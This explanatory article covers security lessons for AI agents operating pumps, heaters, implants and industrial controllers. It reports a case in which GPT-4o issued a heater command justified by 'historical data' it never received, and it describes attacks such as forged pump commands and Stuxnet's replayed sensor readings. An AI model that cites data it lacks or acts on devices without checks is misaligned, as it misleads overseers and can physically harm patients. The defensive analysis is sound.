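# Security lessons for AI agents given access to connected medical and physical devices

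## What does it mean to let an AI agent operate a physical device?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, without a person directing each step. Most agents so far have worked on text and data, for example by writing code, searching files and filling in forms. But a tool is any software that the model can call, and some software runs equipment. Hospitals, factories and water utilities already use pumps, valves and implants that accept commands over a network or a radio link. Letting an agent operate one of these devices means giving it a tool that sends those commands, so that its actions have physical effects.

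Operational technology (OT) refers to the computers and networks that monitor and run physical processes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) includes industrial control, building automation and transport systems in this category. Pacemakers and insulin pumps have different regulators but similar parts. They have one part that measures or keeps time, one that computes the next step, and one that acts on the body. Researchers and investigators have published security flaws in both kinds of equipment for many years. Their findings predate AI agents and are the main evidence of what happens when a machine carries out a command it should have rejected.

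Much of the hoped-for benefit is in saving labour and handling rare emergencies. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) cites an industry estimate that more than 2.1 million US manufacturing jobs could be unfilled by 2030. It also points out that operators seldom meet serious faults, so they have little practice when one comes with a flood of alarms. *Large Language Models for Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025) starts with the cost of conventional controllers. A specialist has to model and tune each one, and do it again when the equipment ages or the goals change. A large language model (LLM), an AI model that reads and produces text, could take new goals in plain words.

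### One command, from sensor to pump

In a simple example, one pump fills a tank that supplies water to a building. A sensor measures the water level as 1.8 metres and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and controls actuators using fixed logic. An actuator is a component that changes the physical world on command, in this case the pump's motor. The PLC's setpoint, the target value it tries to maintain, is 2.0 metres, so it switches the pump on. When the sensor reports that the water has reached that level, the PLC switches the pump off. This is a closed loop because sensor readings determine the next command without a person in between.

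An AI agent can be added to this system. It calls a tool that fetches the latest level, and the AI model receives the number as text, along with its instructions and perhaps a weather forecast. The model then produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the values to pass to it. Here, it requests raising the setpoint to 2.5 metres because a hot afternoon will increase demand. Ordinary software, rather than the model, turns the request into a command and sends it to the PLC. The PLC stores the new setpoint and runs the pump until the sensor reads 2.5 metres.

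So conventional software sits between the model and the motor, and a designer can have it check each command and refuse some of them. Software or hardware that does this outside the AI model is called an enforcement layer. Many plants also have a safety instrumented system, a separate controller used only to bring the process to a safe state when it crosses a limit. In the tank, this could be an independently wired float switch that cuts the pump's power when the water nears the brim, whatever the PLC or the agent has commanded.

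The agent's position in the control loop also matters. In the example, the agent only chooses the target, and the PLC controls the pump from second to second. Control engineers often nest loops this way, with one loop supplying the setpoint for another, and NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. A designer could instead remove the PLC's logic and let the agent switch the pump directly, but then every delay or mistake by the model would affect the motor.

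### Safety, security and permission

Functional safety protects people and property from malfunctioning equipment. For example, if the level sensor sticks at 1.8 metres and the pump keeps running, the float switch prevents a flood. Security protects against intruders, such as someone who raises the setpoint with a stolen password. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight other government agencies, strictly distinguishes the two terms. The distinction matters because the two aims can conflict. A login screen that improves security can reduce safety if it locks the operator out during an overflow. NIST treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable.

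The security distinction between authentication and authorization becomes more important with agents. Authentication is checking who or what sent a command, while authorization is checking whether that sender may give that command now. A PLC that confirms a message came from the agent's account has authenticated it, but a separate authorization check must determine whether that account may drain the tank while firefighters are drawing water from it.

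An agent that misreads a sensor sends its bad command from its own account, so the command passes authentication. Only authorization or a physical barrier like the float switch can stop it. Much installed equipment has weak authentication and authorization. NIST notes that older operational technology may lack even password protection.

### Five degrees of access

The harm an agent can do depends largely on how far along the path to the actuator it can get by itself. This autonomy has five degrees.

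1. Reading data. The agent sees the tank's level and history and can send nothing back. CISA and its partners prefer designs that push data out of the OT network, so that the AI system has no standing way in. Some risk remains even here, since a central store of operational data would help an attacker to plan.
2. Recommending. The agent suggests 2.5 metres for the afternoon, and an operator makes the change by hand or ignores the advice. Medicine has a counterpart in UpDoc, an insulin adviser that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared.
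3. Proposing an action for approval. The agent prepares the exact command, and the system sends it once a person agrees.
4. Acting within fixed limits. The agent changes the setpoint unprompted, but an enforcement layer refuses any value outside, say, 1.5 to 2.6 metres.
5. Acting without fixed limits. The equipment carries out whatever the agent sends. An agent whose only limits are written in its instructions belongs here too, because the model that makes the error is also the one that has to follow the instructions.

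One agent can hold different degrees for different devices. It might read every sensor in a building and control only the garden sprinklers.

The largest step on this ladder is from acting with approval to acting within limits, because after that nobody sees each command before it takes effect. CISA and its partners advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, since a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. They add that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (2026) goes further and calls deploying LLMs directly in safety-critical settings unacceptable, because their output varies from run to run, they can state falsehoods, and they have no built-in understanding of physics.

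However, approval is only as reliable as the operator's judgment. The same government guidance warns that operators who rely heavily on AI can miss what the AI has missed and lose the skill of running equipment by hand. An operator who approves everything in effect gives the agent the next degree of control.

### How equipment differs from office software

An AI agent that operates a physical device can do things that nobody can undo, such as injecting insulin or flooding a basement, whereas a deleted file can usually be restored from a backup. *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026) uses farming to test physical agents partly because a farmer cannot undo irrigation or fertiliser, and learns only at harvest whether the choice was right. An agent that writes software can read an error message and try again, but one that operates equipment may do damage on its first attempt.

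Delays also matter more in operational technology (OT) than in office systems, which can tolerate a slow reply. A correct command that arrives late may be wrong because the process has since changed.

OT components also last longer than office computers, often 10 to 15 years or more compared with about three to five, according to NIST. Many have too little memory or computing power for modern security functions, and some run operating systems that their vendors no longer patch. An agent released this year may therefore send commands to a controller whose designers never imagined that an AI agent would operate it, and the owner may have no practical way to add the missing checks to the controller itself.

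Stopping a device can also do harm. Restarting is the usual remedy for faulty office software, but NIST warns that rebooting an industrial component is usually not acceptable, because many industrial processes run continuously and their owners schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Switching off a pacemaker could kill a patient whose heart depends on it. An off switch for the agent is easy to build, but something still has to run the equipment after the agent stops.

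### A test on two small heaters

Vyas and Mercangöz, at Imperial College London, put language-model agents in direct control of two real Temperature Control Lab kits, which are small heaters on circuit boards. The agents had to hold the average temperature of the two heaters at a target. The researchers placed the kits far enough apart that neither warmed the other, and kept a fan blowing on one of them to imitate a fault.

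In each round, one agent proposed a power level for each heater. A second agent checked whether the proposal would bring the average closer to the target, and a third checked whether the power was within the permitted range of 0 to 0.3 watts. If a proposal failed a check, another agent revised it. For comparison, the researchers ran a PID controller, the standard formula in industry, which makes corrections based on the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing.

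OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a time-weighted average error of 1.03 degrees on the hardware, compared with 0.76 for the PID controller. Because room conditions and varying delays made the physical runs hard to repeat, the researchers also built a digital twin, a software simulation of the heaters. In the simulation, GPT-3.5's error was 0.62 degrees and the PID controller's was 0.21. The researchers describe GPT-3.5's performance as similar to PID control, which is fair for the hardware, where its error was about a third larger, but generous for the simulation, where its error was nearly three times as large.

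Speed was the more serious problem. The agents planned in steps of 30 seconds, yet a decision on the hardware took 34 seconds on average and in one case 73. The heaters stayed on in the meantime, so the temperatures no longer matched the readings in the model's prompt. The mismatch led to more rounds of correction, which took more time. In the simulation, which could pause while the model worked, the average was 12 seconds.

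Some of the model's errors were in the physics. In one case it gave both heaters equal power regardless of their temperatures, and the hotter one overheated. In others it left out heat losses or calculated a long interval in a single step. In one comparison, its forecast for 30 seconds ahead was 3.3 degrees too high.

The limits on the system's actions were less firm than they appeared. The agent that checked the power range was a language model instructed to pass on the verdict of a validation tool. During the hardware run, the system sent proposals back 20 times for breaking the power limit. When the permitted rounds ran out, the software applied the best action found so far. The framework's general design is safer because it hands control to a conservative fallback or a human operator at that point.

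Vyas and Mercangöz acknowledge that their test covers little. The equipment was simple and slow and had a single target, whereas a factory has many units that disturb one another. The commercial models ran in the cloud, which adds unpredictable delays and a network connection that can fail. The researchers still consider PID control the best choice where timing is tight, and suggest that agents start by advising in non-critical roles before anyone trusts them to run a closed loop.

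GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so its error figures don't reliably predict how a current model would perform. The delay may be harder to eliminate, at least in designs where several model calls must finish before the device acts.

A different kind of failure occurred in the greenhouse that Rasheed and colleagues built, a half-metre acrylic box with a live plant inside. GPT-4o controlled the heater and fan, and it generally followed the target temperature reasonably well. In one logged case, the researchers asked it to warm the box from 28.4 to 31 degrees, using records of an earlier run as a guide. The search for those records failed, but the model issued a command anyway. It set the heater to 75 per cent and switched on the fan, which cools the box, citing "historical data" that it had never received. The fault was obvious from the log, but a check on the command's range alone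 would have passed it, because the settings were well within what the heater and fan could do.

Later designs put firmer checks around the model. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) test each proposed action in a simulation of the plant, then apply fixed rules to the result before any actuator moves. If no acceptable plan appears in time, a safety fallback takes over. Kaushik and colleagues likewise put a rule-based guard between their agents and a simulated wheat field. The agents ran on the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna. Over a 241-day season, they managed the crop about as well as a controller trained for the task, and better once the weather and soil changed. Both studies took place entirely in simulation.

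## What security flaws were found in pacemakers and insulin pumps?

Implanted heart devices and insulin pumps accept commands by radio, and security researchers have spent years testing what happens when an unauthorized person sends them. A pacemaker delivers small electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly. An implantable cardioverter defibrillator (ICD) detects dangerously fast rhythms and stops them with a strong shock. Doctors adjust both without surgery by using a programmer, a dedicated computer that exchanges radio messages with the implant. Many patients also have a home monitor, which collects data from the implant and forwards it to the clinic. An insulin pump stays outside the body and delivers insulin under the skin through a thin tube. Some models take instructions from a remote control.

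The flaws differed in detail across products from several manufacturers, but most involved a device obeying a command without adequate proof of who had sent it.

### The 2008 defibrillator study

For *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (2008), Daniel Halperin and colleagues tested a Medtronic ICD that reached the US market in 2003 on a laboratory bench. With general-purpose radio equipment, they could read the name, date of birth and diagnosis stored on the device and follow the heart signals it transmitted.

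The researchers also altered the stored name and clock on the ICD and switched off its treatments. They could make it deliver a small, timed shock that can cause ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that kills within minutes unless stopped. Manufacturers included this function so that doctors, with a team standing by, could provoke the rhythm and check that a new ICD would end it, but the device did not confirm that a doctor was present.

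The researchers also warned that an attacker could drain an ICD's battery by keeping its radio busy. The battery is sealed inside the device, so replacing it requires surgery.

The researchers tested only one model, and their attacks worked at a range of a few centimetres, which they did not try to extend. They also left out the details a reader would need to repeat the work.

The battery was also the main constraint on defences. If the implant had to do cryptographic work every time someone contacted it, an attacker could drain the battery by contacting it repeatedly. Halperin and colleagues therefore proposed three defences powered by the incoming radio signal, as a contactless payment card is, rather than by the implant's battery.

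1. Notification. A small buzzer sounds when someone starts a radio session, so that the patient knows about it.
2. Authentication. The implant sends the programmer a random challenge, and only a programmer that holds the right secret key can compute the correct answer. The implant keeps its main radio off until it has that answer.
3. Key exchange by sound. The implant sends a temporary key as a faint sound that a microphone held against the body can pick up. The patient can hear or feel this happening.

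The team built a prototype and tested the sound through a bag of bacon and minced beef, a stand-in for a human chest.

None of the three defenses is complete. A buzzer doesn't stop an attack by itself, and an unconscious or hard-of-hearing patient may miss it. Authentication blocks attackers who have no key, but every legitimate device programmer has to hold key material, so an attacker can get in by stealing one. Anyone who can get close enough to touch the patient can use the sound channel.

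### Why emergency access conflicts with security

That last weakness is partly deliberate. Suppose a man with an ICD collapses while travelling, and the ambulance takes him to a hospital that has never treated him. The doctor may need to read the device's settings or stop it from delivering unnecessary shocks. She has no password, her patient can't give her one, and his own clinic may be closed. If the device locked her out, he could die. But an attacker can send exactly the same request, and the implant can't distinguish the two because it receives only the radio message.

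One option is to give access to an implant only to people close enough to touch the patient. They could already harm the patient without using a radio, so giving them access adds little risk. In 2011, Shyamnath Gollakota and colleagues instead described a wearable shield that jams unauthorized radio messages to an implant. In an emergency, a doctor can remove the shield so that the implant responds to any programmer again. The shield works with implants that patients already have, but it protects them only if they remember to wear it.

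St. Jude Medical built a universal unlock code into its ICDs so that doctors could communicate with a device in an emergency. In April 2014, an outside assessment commissioned by St. Jude identified the code as an exploitable hazard. In its warning letter *Abbott (St Jude Medical Inc.)* (2017), the FDA found that the company had listed the code as a safety measure but never as a hazard, and so had never properly estimated its risk, even though St. Jude's own procedures required it to check whether each safety measure created new dangers.

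The FDA objected that nobody had weighed the benefit of emergency access for doctors against the risk of a stranger using it, though it did not say that such access was wrong. A secret that opens every unit is also unusually hard to replace, because one leak exposes them all at once.

### The disputed St. Jude disclosure

By then, St. Jude's security was a public controversy. On August 25, 2016, the investment firm Muddy Waters and the security company MedSec alleged that an attacker could crash St. Jude's heart devices or drain their batteries. Muddy Waters had bet that St. Jude's shares would fall and had agreed to give MedSec part of the profits. The shares fell by as much as 10 per cent that day, as Pressman (2016) reported in *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*.

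A University of Michigan team led by Kevin Fu, who had also worked on the 2008 study, then repeated some of the experiments with a new ICD of the same model. The report had presented a set of error messages as proof of a successful attack, but the team got the same messages from a properly working device whose wires were not connected to a heart. The university's *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (2016) quotes Fu comparing the report's reasoning to forgetting to plug in a keyboard and concluding that hackers have taken over the computer. He called the report inconclusive rather than false, and added that patients are far safer with a prescribed device than without it.

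St. Jude sued Muddy Waters. Yet in January 2017 the FDA confirmed that the home monitor, Merlin@home, had flaws that could let an outsider reach a patient's implant and change its programming. St. Jude, which Abbott had just bought, sent a software patch to the monitors. In August the FDA issued a second notice, about the pacemakers themselves. Medtech Insight's *Despite US FDA Alert, Abbott-Muddy Waters Lawsuit Continues* (2017) reported that Abbott was apparently still pursuing the case in September, though it settled later. Muddy Waters and MedSec were right that the products had serious flaws, although some of their published evidence did not show it, as the Michigan team had pointed out.

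The government's technical advisory, CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), lists three weaknesses in the pacemakers. An attacker could bypass the authentication and issue commands. The pacemakers also accepted an unlimited number of radio wake-up requests, each of which used some battery power, and two product families sent patient information unencrypted. An attacker would have needed to be highly skilled and near the patient.

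### When the fix is riskier than the flaw

Abbott responded with new firmware, the software built into the device. It limited the wake-up requests and restricted which commands the pacemaker would accept by radio. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. According to the American Hospital Association (2017), the flaws affected 465,000 pacemakers in the United States and were not known to have harmed any patients.

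The update itself could go wrong. The Register's *Pacemaker patch passes probe by Food and Drug Administration* (2017) quotes the FDA's notice, which gave the rate at which Abbott had seen each problem in earlier updates. Multiplying each rate by 465,000 gives the number of patients expected to have that problem if all 465,000 got the update.

| Malfunction | Rate | Expected patients |
|---|---|---|
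| Old firmware reloads because the update is incomplete | 0.161% | about 749 |
| Device loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | about 107 |
| Device stops working completely | 0.003% | about 14 |

The main harm from the first is a wasted visit, but the last could kill a patient whose heart depends on the pacemaker. The choice was therefore between about 14 failed devices and a type of attack with no known victims.

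Suppose for now that an attacker disabling an unpatched pacemaker would be exactly as bad as a failed update. Updating then reduces the patient's risk only if the chance of such an attack during the rest of the pacemaker's working life is greater than 0.00003, or about one in 33,000. Across the whole group, that would mean more than 14 successful attacks.

However, an attack could do more harm than a failed update, because the update happens in a clinic, where someone can respond, while an attack could happen anywhere. If an attack does *k* times as much harm as a failed update, the threshold for *p* falls to 0.00003 divided by *k*. Doctors could increase *k* by making a failed update less harmful. CISA passed on advice from Abbott's medical advisory board to consider updating the pacemakers of pacing-dependent patients where temporary pacing and a replacement device were at hand. The pacemaker's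 age also matters, because an attacker would have little time to exploit one due for replacement next year.

The probability of an attack, *p*, is the hardest number to estimate. For an ordinary defect, no cases among 465,000 people would suggest a rate below roughly one in 155,000. But attackers decide when to act, and publishing a flaw may prompt them to, so past attacks are not a fair guide to future ones in the way that past update failures are. That explains why the FDA and Abbott left the decision about updating to doctors and patients, and did not recommend removing the devices as a precaution.

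The results were reassuring. Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) covers about 406,000 updates to pacemakers and ICDs worldwide over two years. Complications of any kind followed 0.032 per cent of them, or about 130 patients. Most of those patients felt discomfort from the temporary pacing settings. About 16 needed more surgery, and roughly one had a major harm such as fainting. These figures come from Abbott, which wanted doctors to install the updates. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study that found no pacing failures, but a harm that affects one person in hundreds of thousands will seldom appear in a smaller group.

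Even with these results, only about a quarter of the eligible devices had the new firmware by September 2019.

### A defence that probably caused unnecessary shocks

Leaving the old firmware in place carried a risk that nobody had accounted for. Medical Xpress' *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks* (2022) describes a woman who came to an emergency department after her Abbott ICD shocked her twice. She had felt no symptoms beforehand. Her home monitor had received its security patch automatically, but her ICD still had the old firmware.

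The monitor had connected and disconnected several times in a short period. The ICD treated this as a possible cyberattack and switched to a backup mode, whose standard settings would shock any rhythm faster than 146 beats per minute. The patient had a history of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers, that took her heart rate above 150. A shock is usually the wrong treatment for atrial fibrillation. The doctors thought this was the most likely explanation but could not confirm it, because the ICD does not record heart signals in backup mode.

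Two security measures that worked separately caused the problem in combination, without any attacker. The investigators estimated that almost three quarters of the affected Abbott ICDs had the same combination. The doctors restored the woman's settings, updated the firmware and sent her home. They described hers as the first reported case and expected others.

The ICD's backup mode used standard settings that were safe only for an average patient. Unlike this patient's normal settings, they did not reflect her medical history, so the protective switch to backup mode made the ICD more dangerous to her.

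### The same flaw in 2019

Eleven years after the Halperin study, another group of Medtronic heart devices turned out to have much the same weakness. Their radio link used no authentication, encryption or authorization (Healio, 2019, citing the FDA's notice). CISA's *Medtronic Conexus Radio Frequency Telemetry Protocol* rates the severity of the flaws at 9.3 out of 10. An attacker within short range could intercept or alter the messages without great skill. The FDA knew of no harm to patients from these flaws either, according to Medical Design Briefs.

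The delay is partly due to implants staying in the body for years, with radios designed years before they were implanted.

### Insulin pumps that obeyed strangers

Anyone who controls an insulin pump's dose could kill the patient. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar, which can lead to seizures, unconsciousness and death. If the pump stops, blood sugar rises, and within hours the body may start to produce dangerous amounts of acid, a condition called ketoacidosis.

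Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with type 1 diabetes, told a conference in August 2011 that he had sent unauthorized commands to his own insulin pump. Two months later Barnaby Jack, of the security company McAfee, demonstrated an attack on a Medtronic pump. He said it worked from up to 90 metres away and could make the pump empty its whole reservoir. Both attacks were demonstrations by specialists, and neither harmed a patient.

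In October 2016 the security company Rapid7 published flaws that Radcliffe had found in another product, the Animas OneTouch Ping insulin pump. An attacker could imitate the pump's wireless remote control and trigger a dose. Animas, then part of Johnson & Johnson, wrote to about 114,000 users in the United States and Canada to say the risk was extremely low. It told worried patients that they could switch off the radio link, have the pump vibrate before each dose, or set a maximum dose. Radcliffe advised against panic and wrote that he would let his own child use the pump.

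Switching off the radio removes the flaw, but the patient can no longer use the remote. The vibration gives her a chance to cancel, if she notices it. A maximum dose doesn't fix the flaw, but it limits the harm any single command can do, whoever sends it.

In June 2019, the FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* warned that someone nearby could connect wirelessly to one of Medtronic's older MiniMed pumps and make it deliver too much insulin or none. Medtronic could not update the pumps, so it recalled them and offered replacements to an estimated 4,000 US patients (American Hospital Association, 2019). As with the pacemakers, the FDA knew of no one who had been harmed. Replacing an external pump needs no surgery, so the decision to do it was far easier than with pacemakers.

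The notice also advised patients waiting for a new pump to connect the old one only to Medtronic's own devices and software. Some of them had kept the old pump because it could connect to other devices and software, so following the advice meant giving that up.

### Patients who built their own closed loops

People with type 1 diabetes make dosing decisions all day and often wake at night to check their blood sugar. In the early 2010s, many wore both an insulin pump and a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor under the skin that reports a reading every few minutes. The two devices did not communicate, so patients had to use the readings to adjust the pump themselves. MDedge's *‘DIY’ artificial pancreas systems found to be safe, effective* (2022) recounts how Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and her partner wrote an algorithm that could take over much of this work by connecting a glucose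 monitor to an older pump. They published the code in 2015 for anyone to use.

The older pump was useful to these patients because it accepted commands from a device that its manufacturer had never approved. This weakness worried the FDA, but the patients had no other way to connect such a device. Some looked for second-hand pumps with the old software because later versions blocked these commands.

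Their system, OpenAPS, is a hybrid closed loop. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* describes how it uses glucose readings to adjust the basal insulin, the steady background supply, while the user still orders the larger doses for meals. It first ran on a tiny dedicated computer, and later versions run on a phone. Each user must build and set up their own system, and no regulator oversees it.

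Because its designers did not completely trust their own software, OpenAPS sets a temporary rate that expires after about half an hour instead of permanently changing the pump's programme. If the controller crashes or loses its connection, the pump returns to the background rate that the patient and doctor had already chosen. OpenAPS also limits how much insulin it may add.

Thousands of people adopted such automated insulin systems before anyone had run a randomized trial. In 2019 the FDA warned against using unapproved devices or algorithms for dosing, after a patient needed treatment for an insulin overdose. An unapproved sensor had repeatedly reported glucose levels that were too high, and the automated system had responded with more insulin. The patient's own controller had worked as designed on false readings, without anyone forging a command.

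### The CREATE trial

Burnside, Lewis and colleagues tested the approach in CREATE, a New Zealand trial reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022). They enrolled 48 children aged 7 to 15 and 49 people aged 16 to 70. They randomly assigned 44 participants to an open-source system that used the OpenAPS algorithm on an Android phone, and the other 53 to a pump and a glucose sensor with no automatic link between them.

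The main measure was time in range, the share of the day that a patient's glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. The researchers measured it in the last two weeks of a trial that ran for about 24 weeks. It rose from 61.2 to 71.2 per cent in the open-source group and fell from 57.7 to 54.5 per cent in the control group. After statistical adjustment, time in range was 14 percentage points higher in the open-source group (95 per cent confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or 3 hours and 21 minutes more a day. The effect was similar in children and adults.

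Neither group had any severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. But only 44 people used the system, for half a year, so the trial could easily have missed a rare danger. Everyone also knew which treatment they had, and Lewis was an investigator as well as the co-inventor. Two patients on the open-source system dropped out because of connection problems.

Larger studies without random assignment have had similar findings. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who had started using Loop, a similar system for iPhones. Their time in range increased from 67 to 73 per cent over six months, but they were motivated volunteers whose control was already good, and the study had no comparison group. *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes* (Hejla, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) compared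 open-source systems with a commercial one among young patients in British Columbia and found that glucose control was similar.

So closing a channel can remove a benefit, and a large one for someone who has no other automated system. But the CREATE patients used a preproduction version of a newer pump, the DANA-i, rather than old MiniMed pumps. The benefit came from letting outside software control the dose, which does not require a pump that accepts commands from any sender. A manufacturer could offer a documented connection that verifies the sender. The FDA has since moved in that direction, and in January 2023 it cleared Tidepool Loop, a regulated version of the iPhone software.

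In Medical Xpress' *Medtronic recalls some insulin pumps as FDA warns they could be hacked* (2019), the diabetes specialist Joel Zonszein worried that home-made systems could be at risk because their builders share the instructions online. Published code gives attackers something to study, but it also lets other users find mistakes. The old pumps would have been vulnerable even if OpenAPS had never existed.

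### What is known about harm to patients

No regulator has publicly confirmed an injury or death from a deliberate attack on a pacemaker, ICD or insulin pump. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) reviews all 18 security notices that the FDA issued between June 2013 and January 2025, which cover hospital infusion pumps, patient monitors and laboratory machines as well as the devices described above. Menon rates 17 of the 18 flaws as high severity, and the FDA reported no injuries from any of them.

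Two notices came before 2017, fifteen from 2017 to 2022, and one afterwards, which is a less clear trend than the marked increase Menon sees. The number of notices depends on what researchers choose to examine and when the FDA decides to warn the public, so it is a poor measure of the danger.

The latest notice in the review, from January 30, 2025, concerned bedside monitors that display vital signs such as heart rate and blood oxygen. The Chinese company Contec made them, and other firms also sold them under their own names. The FDA and CISA warned that the software contained a backdoor and could send patient data to an outside address, and that someone could take control of a monitor and make it malfunction. The security company Claroty also examined the software and considered the flaw careless design rather than a deliberate backdoor. The risk to a hospital is similar either way. A monitor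 doesn't physically act on a patient, but nurses and doctors base treatment on its readings, and an AI agent with access to those readings would do the same.

The absence of confirmed harm deserves some weight. These devices have been in millions of bodies for many years, and an attacker would usually have to get close to one particular victim, who could be hurt in simpler ways. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because attacks could go unnoticed. A device that cannot tell forged commands from genuine ones cannot log which were forged. In 2020, the FDA warned that an attack on GE Healthcare's monitoring stations might pass for normal network traffic. If a pump user dies of low blood sugar, people may not suspect an attack, because low blood sugar is a known danger of insulin itself.

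Ordinary faults have done far more documented damage than security flaws. The FDA's 2017 letter to Abbott discussed at length ICD batteries that could short-circuit and run down early. St. Jude had told its medical advisers in November 2014 that no death was directly related to the problem, although it had already examined a device from a patient who died. Another fault switched some Boston Scientific pacemakers permanently into a limited safety mode, and Cardiovascular Business' *Boston Scientific pacemakers recalled again* links it to more than 800 injuries and two deaths. The company's latest update also corrects two unintended effects of the previous one.

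### Lessons for a software controller

An AI agent that adjusts a pump would be more like the patients' phones than like an attacker. Its mistaken commands would pass authentication, as those of the water tank's agent would. In 2018, the FDA warned of a similar problem with heart devices. Medtronic's clinic programmers did not properly verify their connection before downloading new software, so an outsider could in principle have altered one of these machines. Implants would then have received harmful commands from a genuine programmer.

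The Animas pump's maximum dose and the shorter list of radio commands in Abbott's update would both limit the harm that even a trusted sender could do. This suggests that the pump should enforce the dose limit and that an agent should have no way to raise it. The agent's tools should not include test functions such as the ICD shock that induces fibrillation.

Some limits should depend on the patient's condition at that moment. Abbott's firmware update suspends shock treatment for about three minutes, so the programmer doesn't offer it, even to an authorized doctor, if it detects that the heart is beating fast. An agent's commands need the same kind of check, because a dose that is safe before a meal can be dangerous if the patient has missed one. But the check can fail if the sensor is wrong, as the 2019 overdose showed, so the pump also needs a dose limit that doesn't depend on the glucose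 reading.

Manufacturers also have to test that a device rejects unauthorized connections and unsafe commands. St. Jude required its home monitor to open network connections only to authorized systems. According to the FDA, the company's testers confirmed that the monitor connected to an authorized system but never checked that it rejected others. Tests of an AI agent could easily leave the same gap, since giving a hundred correct doses doesn't show how the pump would respond to a wrong one.

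Designers will be tempted to give agents emergency overrides too, perhaps so that an agent can act quickly when no doctor is available. St. Jude's unlock code is a reason to treat any such override as a hazard from the start and to estimate its risk separately. An override that only a person at the bedside can use is safer than one the agent can use, because an agent that misjudges the emergency would use it at the worst time.

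Updates need more thought than they get in office software. An AI model may change several times a year, whereas many implants never receive even one firmware update. Every new version of the model puts the dose limits at risk if they are in the model or its instructions. Putting them in simple code on the device lets the owner replace the agent without touching them, and that code needs changing less often. The code must still be updatable, or the owner will be unable to fix its flaws, as Medtronic was with the MiniMed. The FDA's rules determine whether a manufacturer is legally required to provide such updates.

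The patient-built systems offer the most useful model because they are software controllers that people have lived with for years. OpenAPS gives the pump temporary instructions, and the pump returns to a sensible default when they expire. An agent could work the same way, with each command expiring unless the agent renews it. But the default has to suit the individual patient, or losing the agent could do to them what the backup mode did to the woman with the Abbott ICD.

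## How have intruders and mistaken commands harmed industrial plants?

Attackers have done physical harm through industrial equipment several times. They have spilled sewage, cut off electricity and stopped a turbine, and they probably broke centrifuges. No regulator has confirmed that an attacker hurt a patient through a pacemaker or an insulin pump, but investigators' published accounts of the industrial attacks give some idea of which protections work when someone sends a harmful command to machinery.

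### Maroochy, 2000

Maroochy Shire, a district in Queensland, Australia, had 142 sewage pumping stations. A small computer at each one received instructions by radio, started and stopped the pumps, and sent alarms to a central computer. Early in 2000, pumps in this new system did not run when they should have, alarms failed to arrive, and stations lost contact.

Abrams and Weiss use court records to reconstruct the cause of the sewage spill in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*. Vitek Boden had supervised the installation for a contractor, Hunter Watertech. He resigned in December 1999, and the council refused him a job the next month. He then drove around the district with a stolen station computer, a laptop and a two-way radio, sending commands to the pumping stations. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel.

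The commands worked because Boden had set the stolen computer to identify itself as one of the council's own stations, and the system did not verify that identity. An engineer traced some of the false messages to station 14, went to look, and found it working properly. He gave the real station a new number so that any further message from "14" had to be false, but Boden then switched to another number.

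A filter that checked only the content of messages would also have failed to distinguish the attacker from the repair crew. At his trial, Boden pointed out that identical messages had come from three different addresses on one day, and argued that a malfunction or the council's employees could have produced them. The prosecution's experts replied that maintenance staff trying to repair the damage had sent two of the three sets.

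Nobody suspected an attack for weeks. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the council assumed the new system was faulty and had the contractor reinstall it. The system kept no log, so the engineers could see little of what was happening. They began recording the radio traffic in early February and confirmed on March 16 that a person was responsible. The council sent workers to run pumps by hand, but they could not keep up, and sewage overflowed on March 26. Police caught Boden in April. The council and the contractor together spent more than 676,000 Australian dollars, and the number of faults did not return to normal until October.

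A log of every command and its source, kept from the first day, would have shortened all this. A newly installed AI agent will also have faults at first, and without such a log its owner could easily mistake an attack for one of them.

### Natanz and the false readings

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, attacked controllers of the kind used at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant had thousands of centrifuges, which spin rotors very fast to separate one form of uranium from another. The centrifuges broke often, so Iran had added a protection system that isolated failing ones and released excess gas pressure.

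Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* describes an early version of Stuxnet that took over the controllers of this protection system. The malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it raised the pressure. The operators' screens showed a healthy plant, and the alarms did not go off because the alarm software relied on the same readings. The plant's original control program kept running, but with false inputs and outputs that had no effect. A later version of Stuxnet made the rotors spin at harmful speeds instead.

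Langner, an industrial security specialist, thinks the attackers wanted to wear the rotors out rather than wreck them all at once, because a mass failure would have led Iranian engineers to the cause.

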